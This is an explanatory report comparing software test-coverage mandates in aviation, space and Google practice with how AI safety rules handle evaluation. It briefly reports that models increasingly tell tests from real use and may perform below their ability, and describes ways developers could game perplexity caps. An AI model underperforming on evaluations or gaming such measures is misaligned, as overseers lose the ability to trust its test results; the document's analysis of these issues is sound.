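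In the regressional variant, the measure reflects both what people care about and something else, so choosing the highest value selects for both. The test on Umer's team reached 40% because it happened to run a lot of code. A manager who rewards the team with the highest coverage is partly rewarding tests like that one. In AI testing, the score often partly reflects luck. Suppose five models are equally safe, and each gives a harmful answer to 5% of attacks. If a tester tries 100 attacks on each, the model with the best score will on average give fewer than three harmful answers, but a customer who picks it for that score gets a model no safer than the others.

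In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down at the far end. This is why Fowler is content with coverage in the upper 80s but suspicious of 100%. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions published in 2020, shows a similar pattern. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 as models improved. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and a score of 99% would suggest that it had seen the answer key.

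The causal variant occurs when people raise a measure without changing what used to make it high. Careful testers tend to produce high coverage, but requiring that coverage doesn't make anyone more careful. In the same way, an AI developer that worries about its Portuguese-speaking users will probably write many Portuguese prompts. If a rule demands fifty prompts in each language, a less concerned developer can translate the same fifty English prompts into nine other languages. It will meet the requirement, but none of its prompts will depend on local slang or on what people in Brazil actually ask.

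In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A supplier facing a deadline might mark difficult code as unreachable to avoid testing it. An AI developer that expects its meal planner to give bad advice about fasting could put fasting in a broad "nutrition" category, test only questions about vitamins, and then report that it had covered every risk category on its list.

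Only the adversarial variant depends on somebody trying to exploit the measure. A rule can forbid gaming, which means raising a measured value without improving what it is meant to indicate, and can punish those who are caught. It is harder to write a rule against honest developers gradually directing their effort towards whatever the tool counts. The developers described by Scott Bain, whom Umer quotes, break no rule when they write tests because the boss says so and put in the required effort "and not one bit more".

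Marick describes how easily a diligent tester can drift into writing tests to satisfy the measure. A coverage report might show that no test has run the error checks on lines 343, 354 and 399 of a dialog box. The obvious response is to find three inputs that trigger those lines. Marick advises the tester to think instead about all the mistakes a user could make in that dialog box. Testing for those mistakes will probably cover the three lines anyway and may reveal that other checks are missing. Both approaches end up with the same coverage, so a coverage target gives testers no reason to choose the slower one.

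### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies have had a similar argument about a capability threshold rather than test coverage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

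Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sample, the tester takes *p*, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

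OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that neither man said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model, among other things, to write code and solve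 scientific problems.

Gaming a capability limit means making a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Very small probabilities would also distort the result. A model's perplexity would rise from 4 to about 5 if it gave one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

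Auditors would easily spot a missing Z. Larsen and colleagues are less sure about a company that changes how it divides text into tokens, or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Either change could alter the measurement, and it may be unclear whether that counts as gaming.

A limit could also become less effective without gaming if companies put their effort into the later stages of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov studied models whose trained parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general index of capability rose about 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' private models followed the same pattern, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

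Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think outsiders would probably notice the worst gaming and that companies could then amend the standard. They also think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), because perplexity is at least a concrete measurement. This is a problem for people who want no number at all, since a developer can also game whatever replaces it.

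### How the standards answer the critics

Engineers working under the aviation and space standards can reply that most tricks for raising code coverage already break the rules. Under ECSS, a supplier can't rely on tests without assertions or simply mark awkward code as unreachable. DO-178C excludes test inputs that a tool derived from the code unless someone can trace them to a requirement. The main exception is splitting decisions, which Arregui wants to forbid.

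They can also reply that Fowler's alternative would not work for them. In his view, a team is testing enough if bugs rarely reach production and programmers rarely hesitate to change code for fear of causing bugs. The owners of a shopping website can learn this from experience and lose a few orders, but HETE-2's engineers would have had to wait until the satellite was in orbit to find out.

But enforcing these rules takes away some of the simplicity that made coverage attractive to auditors. Careful tests and tests without assertions can produce the same percentage, so an inspector has to read the tests to tell them apart. Fowler thinks coverage is of little value to managers because they need a technical background to judge whether the tests are good or whether an untested line is a problem. A regulator who receives a coverage figure from an AI company is in much the same position. If regulators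 adopted aviation's 100% target without its checks, a company could comply by sending the model a prompt in every risk category and never reading the answers.

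## The case for reporting coverage without a pass mark

Developers could report their coverage and explain what they left untested, and a reviewer would decide whether the testing was adequate, with no required minimum. People who favour this approach agree with Fowler that targets encourage poor tests, and with NASA that developers should account for whatever they haven't tested. Google manages most of its software roughly this way, and the main AI safety rules in Europe and the United States also leave the amount of testing to judgement.

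### Low coverage is stronger evidence than high coverage

If test coverage is 30%, the tests never ran the other 70% of the code. Coverage of 95% is much weaker evidence that the code is well tested, because code counts as covered even when the tests that run it contain no assertions. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), three engineers writing on Google's testing blog, conclude that coverage is most useful for showing what the tests missed.

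The same is true of AI testing. If a developer reports that it tested two of nine languages, readers know that seven went untested, but if it reports all nine, they still don't know whether the Portuguese prompts were any good. A 100% requirement therefore makes developers work towards the least informative figure.

Arguelles and colleagues would rather have engineers discuss whether particular untested lines need tests than pursue an arbitrary coverage percentage. A line that charges a customer's card almost certainly needs a test, but one that only writes a debugging message may not. They think no single percentage suits every product, because the right amount of testing depends on how much damage a failure would do, how often people will change the code and how long it will stay in use.

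### How Google uses coverage

Programmers disagree about coverage much as people who write AI rules do. Ivanković (2014) described some who would enforce a percentage, some who use coverage only to find gaps, and some who think measuring it does harm by creating false confidence. Google mostly uses it to find gaps.

At Google, a colleague reviews each code change before it takes effect. *Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) describes a review tool that colours a line's number green if a test has run that line and orange if none has. The reviewer can ask the programmer for another test or accept the change without one. Google sets no company-wide minimum, but projects can sign up to voluntary coverage levels that start at 60%, 75% and 90%.

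Individual teams can also set a minimum, and Arguelles and colleagues encourage them to block releases that fall below it. They warn that engineers may then do only enough to reach it, as Marick also suspected.

Google's safety-critical projects have stricter requirements. Some use mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the program and counts how many the tests detect. Google's practice is therefore a good argument for letting the team behind an ordinary product choose its own coverage target, but a weaker one for giving the same freedom to the developer of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

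Google has also tested whether showing people coverage figures changes what they do. *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company hid the figures in about 29,000 randomly chosen reviews over three months in 2019 and compared these with a similar number of ordinary reviews. The median change in coverage during the review was zero in both groups. The figures did save reviewers time. In the main comparison, they spent a median of 584 seconds on a change when they could see coverage and 658 seconds when they couldn't.

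This result suggests that publishing coverage figures may not be enough to improve testing, but an effect would have been hard to find at Google. The median change already had more than 90% coverage when its review began, and programmers had been seeing the figures for years.

Pointing out specific gaps worked better. Google built a tool that looks for untested lines similar to code that its programmers usually test or that runs often in live products, and comments on them during code review. While introducing the tool, the company posted some comments and hid others for comparison. Coverage of the flagged lines improved in 8% of cases where the comment was hidden, 12% where it appeared but nobody responded, and more than half where somebody endorsed it. People probably endorsed comments they already meant to act on, so the last figure overstates the tool's effect. In one review, though,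 a colleague asked for a test the tool had suggested, and the programmer found a bug while adding it.

An AI regulator with a table of coverage figures would probably have to do something similar, for example by asking why nobody had tested long conversations in Portuguese.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of these developers have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they meet these obligations. The code avoids numerical targets by design. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, strengthened the reporting commitments instead and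 warned readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

The final Code requires signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, they must run evaluations that are at least "state of the art" and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code lists "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a sound evaluation but doesn't specify how many prompts, languages or types of attack would be enough.

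The closest the Code comes to a quota is giving 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods, but a team could test fifty prompts or fifty thousand in that time.

The Code is more specific about what developers must report. A developer must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases a model. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would probably expose a very unreliable automatic grader but could easily miss a less serious problem. If the grader had misjudged half the answers, the samples would have a 97% chance of including at least one mistake.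 If it had misjudged one answer in ten, the chance would be only 41%.

The developer must also explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why. ECSS and DO-178C similarly make suppliers account for untested code, but the Code doesn't start from a fixed list of things to test. It also doesn't require a coverage percentage or a list of untested combinations, so the AI Office may have to spot omissions itself.

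The developer first decides whether it has tested enough, but the AI Office can disagree. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out the powers that the Office gained on 2 August 2026. The Office can request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

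The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

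### Voluntary guidance from NIST

Federal guidance on AI testing in the United States is voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft guide to benchmark evaluations. NIST's *New Report* announces another publication, AI 800-3, on using statistical models to make benchmark results more valid. Neither publication requires a developer to run a particular number of tests or assigns an official to decide whether the developer has run enough.

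NIST's more general AI Risk Management Framework gives advice close to a rule on reporting gaps. It recommends that organisations document the risks they "will not — or cannot —" measure, as quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The profile adds that developers should record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. Under this advice, a developer that couldn't test how a year of daily use of its meal planner affects people would say so in its report.

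Even with guidance on reporting, readers must decide what the results mean. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) explicitly excludes the interpretation of results.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

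The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no minimum amount of testing, so a developer can comply by promising modest testing and carrying it out.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

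Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much these audits improve testing will depend on the standard the auditors use. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework can find that the developer skipped a promised test, but can't find that the framework promised too few tests.

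| Rule | Testing | Minimum amount of testing | Who judges whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art evaluations of each systemic risk | None, though it suggests at least 20 business days | The developer, then the AI Office |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | None | The evaluator |
| SB 53 (California) | Risk assessments under the developer's own framework | None | The developer, though the state can enforce its framework |
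| RAISE Act (New York) | Risk assessments under the developer's own framework | None | The developer, though the state can fine it for violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Risk assessments under the developer's own framework | None | The developer, with independent audits from 2028 |

### Safety cases as an alternative to checklists

A reviewer without a pass mark needs some way to tell which coverage gaps matter, and a safety case can provide one. In a safety case, the developer claims that the system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks that claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. British industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades.

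For the meal planner, the main claim might be that it won't give advice that puts a user in hospital. The developer could argue that the planner refuses to design extreme diets, and that a separate filter blocks any dangerous plan that gets through. Red-team results would support the claim about refusals. If the red team had worked only in English, a reviewer would see that this claim was unproven in the other eight languages and would look harder at the filter. If the filter rejects any plan with too few calories, it may work equally well in all nine. A reviewer with only a checklist would see eight empty boxes and couldn't tell whether they mattered.

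*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from inability depends heavily on tests that bring out everything the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so a low score may only mean that the model performed below its ability. Running more prompts of the same kind wouldn't show whether it had, but a developer making a safety case would have to address the possibility.

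The justification that the EU Code requires is close to a safety case, although developers don't have to set it out claim by claim.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case was riddled with errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the customer didn't realise how much work remained. Stating those percentages on the first page would have made the remaining work hard to miss, which is a good reason to require a coverage figure alongside the argument.

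### Discretion, enforcement and comparison

Critics object that this approach gives developers too much discretion. Under the EU Code, a developer hoping to release a model designs most of the tests, sets its own risk thresholds and writes the argument that the risk is acceptable. The Future Society, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell complain in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results.

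The usual reply is that a required number would leave much of this discretion in place, since a developer told to run fifty prompts per language would still write the prompts. The Code at least stops developers from omitting any of its four named risks and lets the AI Office examine a model itself. But these safeguards depend on the Office using its powers. The letter asks the Office to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

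A duty to test adequately is also harder to enforce than a duty to run fifty prompts. Anyone can see that 49 prompts are too few, but a company's lawyers could dispute at length what counts as "appropriate", which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. The AI Office has limited staff for such disputes. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people.

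That may be enough if they have few companies to supervise. In a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters say they expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, which would give the unit at least two people for each. They also want the Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, so the meaning of "adequate" should become clearer with time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months will affect whether developers take the Code seriously. Those choices may also create unofficial minimums. If the Office accepts fifty prompts per language from one company, others will probably submit fifty, and that number will become a pass mark that nobody has debated.

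Comparing reports is difficult too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' disclosures about their methods with the Code's requirements. One entry refers to "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on 20% of single attempts would solve it within five attempts about 67% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A reader comparing one company's single-attempt score with another's pass@5 score could easily conclude that the second model was much more capable, even if the two were equally capable.

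A regulator could make developers' coverage figures comparable without setting a pass mark, by requiring the same risk categories, number of attempts and method of counting. A pass mark alone wouldn't make them comparable, as the strict and looser forms of MC/DC show. The Code gives the AI Office most of what it needs to compare developers fairly, because they must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation. The public gets much less, because developers have to publish only a summary of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether two companies ran the same test.

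## Do coverage targets produce tests that find more faults?

Advocates of a required coverage number expect it to produce better tests, and critics expect worse ones. Researchers have checked by planting faults in software for cockpit displays, satellites and an infusion pump, then counting how many the tests detect. The results give some support to both sides. Coverage has mostly been useful for finding what a set of tests missed, and much less reliable as a goal when writing tests.

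### Grading tests by planting faults

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a working program and puts one small fault into each, for example by changing an "and" to an "or" or deleting a condition. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. The tests detect a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants they detect.

The thruster should fire when A and (B or C) is true. Its four tests, TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT, reach 100% MC/DC, but they don't detect every mutant:

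| Mutant | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| A or B or C | FTF, TFF |
| A and B and C | TTF, TFT |
| A and B | TFT |
| (A and B) or C | None |
| A and exactly one of B and C | None |

The mutation score is three out of five, or 60%. Adding FTT would catch the misplaced brackets, and adding TTT would catch the last mutant.

Parsai and Demeyer (2021), in *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting*, list four things that must happen before a test reveals a fault. The test has to run the faulty line, the fault has to put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state has to affect the output, and the test has to check that output. Statement coverage measures only the first, while a mutation score depends on all four, so tests without assertions get a very low mutation score.

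Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is 10 or more does the same thing. Researchers try to leave these mutants out of the total, but no tool can recognise all of them.

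Planted faults, called mutants, are also only a stand-in for the mistakes programmers make. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared them with 357 real faults in five Java programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, and the share of mutants detected was a better guide to real fault detection than statement coverage.

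### Tests generated for coverage against random tests

Gay and colleagues compared tests generated for coverage with random tests on seven systems. Rockwell Collins built four of them for aircraft: two parts of a cockpit display manager, and the lateral and vertical logic of a flight guidance system. The fifth was a NASA example that models a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station. The other two, a dose manager and an alarm system, came from an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient.

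The team made 250 mutants of each system. A model checker then generated tests for a coverage measure, and the team kept only those that added coverage, assuming testers would prefer a small set. It repeated this selection 50 times and matched each set with random tests of the same total length. Length means the number of steps, because all seven systems run in a loop, reading inputs and producing outputs at every step. In a random test, every input takes an arbitrary valid value at each step.

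The table shows the median share of mutants that the tests detected when they checked only the system's outputs, which is the usual practice:

| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
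| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, dose manager | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Random tests did better on all four aircraft systems. They also did better there when the model checker aimed for decision coverage, or for condition coverage, which requires each condition to be true at least once and false at least once. Across these twelve comparisons, the targeted tests detected between 2.6% and 59.2% fewer faults. (The paper's introduction gives 40.6% as the largest gap, but its detailed results include the bigger one, for decision coverage on the first part of the cockpit display.)

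On the other three systems, random tests did much worse. Large parts of these programs run only after a particular sequence of inputs, which a random test seldom produces. For the docking system, random tests achieved less than 50% MC/DC, while the model checker found the right sequences and achieved about 92%. Even so, the model checker's tests detected fewer than a quarter of the planted faults. A coverage target may therefore help most with code that is hard to reach, such as the error handling on HETE-2, but tests that reach the code can still miss its faults.

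### Why the tests missed faults in code they had run

Gay and colleagues repeated the experiment with tests that checked every internal variable as well as the outputs. On the first part of the cockpit display, the MC/DC tests detected 88.6% of the faults, up from 18.6%. The same tests had been triggering faults before, but the resulting errors had seldom reached an output. Checking every variable is rarely practical because somebody would have to specify the correct value of each one.

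The model checker's tests were often only a step or two long and tended to change only a few inputs, leaving the rest at false or zero. This was enough to meet the coverage measure. The random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input, so errors had more chances to appear.

Observable MC/DC, a stricter measure designed to deal with this problem, requires each condition to affect something the test checks, not just the decision that contains it. TTF, TFF and FFT were enough for 100% MC/DC in the version of the thruster program with a separate "request" variable. Observable MC/DC would also require TFT, because the drift signal in FFT changes the request but can't make an unarmed thruster fire.

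Tests generated for Observable MC/DC detected more faults than random tests of equal length on all seven systems. On the aircraft systems, they detected between 90.5% and 97.5% of the faults. Some of this improvement came from longer sets of tests. On the first part of the cockpit display, random tests also improved, from 36.0% to 83.5%, when the team lengthened them to match.

Observable MC/DC is also hard to satisfy. The model checker achieved only about 51% coverage on the docking system and 56% on the dose manager. If a standard required 100%, a supplier with a similar tool might have to cover or explain nearly half of the docking system's conditions by hand.

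### Using coverage to check existing tests

Gay and colleagues also used coverage to pick small sets from 1,000 existing random tests, keeping the coverage of the whole collection. On the aircraft systems, the sets picked for MC/DC detected 1.2% to 6.8% more faults than other random tests of the same length. The largest gain for any coverage measure was 13.1%. The other three systems, where the random tests had missed much of the code, showed little or no gain.

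This approach produced a second set of tests with 100% MC/DC for the first part of the cockpit display. These tests detected 34.7% of the faults, nearly twice as many as the model checker's tests, which also had 100% MC/DC. An auditor who saw only the coverage figures couldn't have told the two sets apart.

Aviation engineers are supposed to write tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. Gay and colleagues endorse that order but think that following it depends in practice on the tester's honesty. Even under DO-178C, a tester could generate the inputs first and match them to requirements afterwards, unless someone noticed.

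The infusion pump also came with ten real faults that its developers later fixed. For example, the pump could start with an empty drug reservoir. If it stopped partway through a dose the patient had requested, the patient could request another as soon as it restarted. When the tests for the dose manager checked only outputs, a median of 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. This difference matters less in practice because one failing test is enough to alert a tester. But most of these faults were things that the developers had forgotten or the specification had left unclear, and coverage doesn't measure missing code.

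### More coverage or just more tests?

A team with 90% coverage usually has more tests than a team with 50%, so it may find more faults because it does more testing. To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of tests, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random subsets from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs. The subsets ranged from 3 tests to 3,000.

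They measured the link between coverage and fault detection with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of subsets in which the one with higher coverage detects more mutants, minus the share in which it detects fewer. A tau of 1 means that the subset with higher coverage always detects more mutants, and a tau of 0 means that coverage doesn't help predict which subset detects more.

When the subsets could be of any size, tau was between about 0.8 and 0.95. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of equal size, tau fell to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents. At those values, the subset with higher coverage detected more mutants in roughly 73% to 93% of pairs. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, tau fell to about zero. Stricter measures of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

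Inozemtseva and Holmes told standards bodies that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may increase costs without necessarily increasing quality. Their data are a weak basis for that warning, because even the developers' full test suites covered only 27% to 91% of statements, and 9% to 70% by the measure closest to MC/DC. Some of the earlier studies they review found that coverage made little difference until it was very high. They answer that a benefit that appears only at 90% coverage is no use to most developers, who never reach that level. But the maker of a flight control system has to reach it.

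Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, came to a very different conclusion at the same conference. They compared many open-source Java projects with one another, instead of comparing subsets of tests within each project. Statement coverage was a strong predictor of how many mutants a project's tests detected, and taking the number of tests into account didn't improve the prediction. They argue that this comparison is closer to real life, because developers seldom choose between two sets of tests for the same program and usually want to know whether the one set they have is any good.

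A regulator who receives a coverage report would want to know whether higher coverage means that the tests find more faults. Even if the two are strongly correlated among projects that choose their own coverage, the correlation may not hold under a mandate, because raising coverage may not itself improve fault detection. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

Holmes and Gopinath later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which tries to explain the disagreement. It argues that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests constant, because developers raise coverage largely by adding tests, perhaps one for each function. Large test sets with low coverage and small ones with high coverage are practically unattainable. In an analysis of 231 real faults, test sets with higher coverage were more likely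 to detect the fault and were also larger.

Both comparisons can help judge a mandate. If a requirement makes a team write another hundred tests and those tests find faults, the requirement has improved the software, even if the improvement came only from having more tests. Comparing sets of equal size shows whether the team could have found more faults by using the same effort differently.

### Planted faults in satellite software

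Lee, Pastore and Briand (2025), in *Fuzzing-based Mutation Testing of C/C++ CPS*, planted faults in five programs from satellite systems in current use. They put faults only in statements that the developers' tests had executed, so the mutation scores show how well the tests checked the code they reached:

| Program | Lines of code | Tests | Statement coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
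| Mathematical library for flight software | 5,402 | 4,042 | 100% | 81.8% |
| Utility library for nanosatellites | 10,576 | 201 | 83.2% | 71.2% |
| Control software for a ship-tracking satellite | 2,235 | 384 | 95.4% | 65.4% |
| Ground software for Sentinel-5 data | 54,696 | 36 | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| Data-encoding library | 7,260 | 139 | 95.8% | 58.3% |

The mathematical library was the only program whose tests achieved full MC/DC, and it had the highest mutation score, though its tests still missed nearly one mutant in five. This gives some support to a coverage target, but the library also had more than ten times as many tests as any other program, which may also explain its score. It complies with category B of the ECSS standard, which leaves the level of MC/DC to the supplier and customer, so the standard alone doesn't explain why its developers tested so thoroughly.

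The other two libraries make a fairer comparison because each had about 19 tests per thousand lines. The data-encoding library had higher coverage than the utility library but a much lower mutation score. If faults were spread evenly through the code and the tests missed every fault in the statements they didn't execute, the utility library's tests would detect about 59% of all faults and the data-encoding library's about 56%. The data-encoding library's extra coverage therefore wouldn't make up for its tests' weaker checking.

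Researchers have found similar gaps in other safety-critical industries. In one study, they planted faults in airborne software that had already met its certification coverage requirements, and found weaknesses in the tests that coverage analysis and manual review had missed. Parsai and Demeyer used mutation testing on part of a medical imaging system made by Agfa HealthCare and on four open-source programs, and found weaknesses in the tests that branch coverage hadn't revealed.

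These results might suggest replacing the coverage target with a target for the mutation score, which Inozemtseva and Holmes think may be a good substitute. However, Delgado-Pérez, Habli and Gregory (2018) say in *Evaluation of Mutation Testing in a Nuclear Industry Case Study* that the cost of mutation testing has traditionally kept companies from adopting it. The medical imaging study involved about 12,000 mutants in 38,000 lines of code, although Parsai and Demeyer reduced the work to an acceptable level by testing only about a third of the mutants.

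The denominator of a mutation score is a harder problem, because it depends on which faults the tool plants and how many of the undetected mutants are equivalent to the original program. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that the developers' full set of tests missed as equivalent, which removed 35% of the mutants for Apache POI. That was a reasonable shortcut for comparing subsets of the same tests, but a supplier who excluded every mutant its own tests missed would always score 100%.

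### What the HETE-2 testers found

The HETE-2 study is closer to how the standards work, because testers checked the satellite's software against its specification before looking at coverage. The specification tests found serious mistakes by themselves, including a threshold a thousand times too large. The coverage work then exposed the paddle error, the magnetometer crash and a flaw in how the software handled a broken sun sensor. If one sensor's readings failed, the program ignored all the sensors' readings, which was sensible during a brief interruption but not after a permanent failure.

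Dupuy and Leveson found that every test they added for MC/DC concerned an important feature of the software, contrary to critics' complaint that MC/DC makes engineers switch variables on and off just to satisfy the measure. They also found one problem that decision coverage would have missed, though it would have done no damage in flight.

But the study had no comparison group. Gay and colleagues point out that earlier studies of MC/DC can't show whether it works because it picks good tests or only because it requires a lot of them. Nobody knows what the HETE-2 testers would have found if they had spent the same hours simulating more failures. They might have tried a failed magnetometer anyway. They seem less likely to have found the paddle error, because the simulated flights looked normal with the fault in place.

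### When AI writes the tests

When people had to write every test by hand, high coverage was at least evidence of effort. Gay and colleagues noted in 2015 that the usual coverage measures dated from that time and that test generators had since improved greatly. Language models make high coverage even easier to reach.

Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models wrote drivers, small programs that feed test inputs to other software. The models produced drivers that compiled and covered the code for 91% of 86 programming interfaces. But in 39% of cases they broke the interface's rules, for instance by setting up a parameter incorrectly. Code that runs in such a test counts as covered even though a correctly written program would never use it that way. If the test fails, an engineer has to find out whether the fault is in the software or the driver.

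Automatic tests can do better when they target faults. Lee and colleagues' tool MOTIF takes a mutant that the developers' tests missed and runs it alongside the original program. It tries large numbers of inputs, guided by coverage, to find one that makes the two programs behave differently. On the satellite software, it detected between about 40% and 89% of these mutants, depending on the program, so the developers' tests had missed many detectable faults.

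MOTIF uses the original program as its oracle, though, so it cannot detect faults already in that program. An engineer still has to check the output against the requirements.

A language model that writes tests from the code can make the same mistake. A model that works from the requirements might avoid it, and might also test the drift signal at exactly 10 seconds. Coverage could be 100% in either case, so a regulator who accepts AI-written tests would need to know whether the model based the expected results on the code or the requirements.

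### What this means for a mandate

None of these studies required some teams to reach a coverage target and let others work without one. Gay and colleagues studied tests from a model checker, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied random subsets of tests, and the open-source projects were mostly free to test as they liked. The airborne software had met a coverage mandate, but nobody built the same software without one for comparison. Better evidence would probably have to come from companies that work under DO-178C, but Dupuy and Leveson say these companies are, "with good reason", unwilling to publish details of their testing.

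A mandate may therefore work better when people write the tests than these experiments suggest. A model checker covers a line with the shortest input it finds, but an engineer trying to cover the same line may wonder why it never ran, which is how the HETE-2 testers noticed the paddle error. However, an engineer with a deadline may use a tool to generate the tests.

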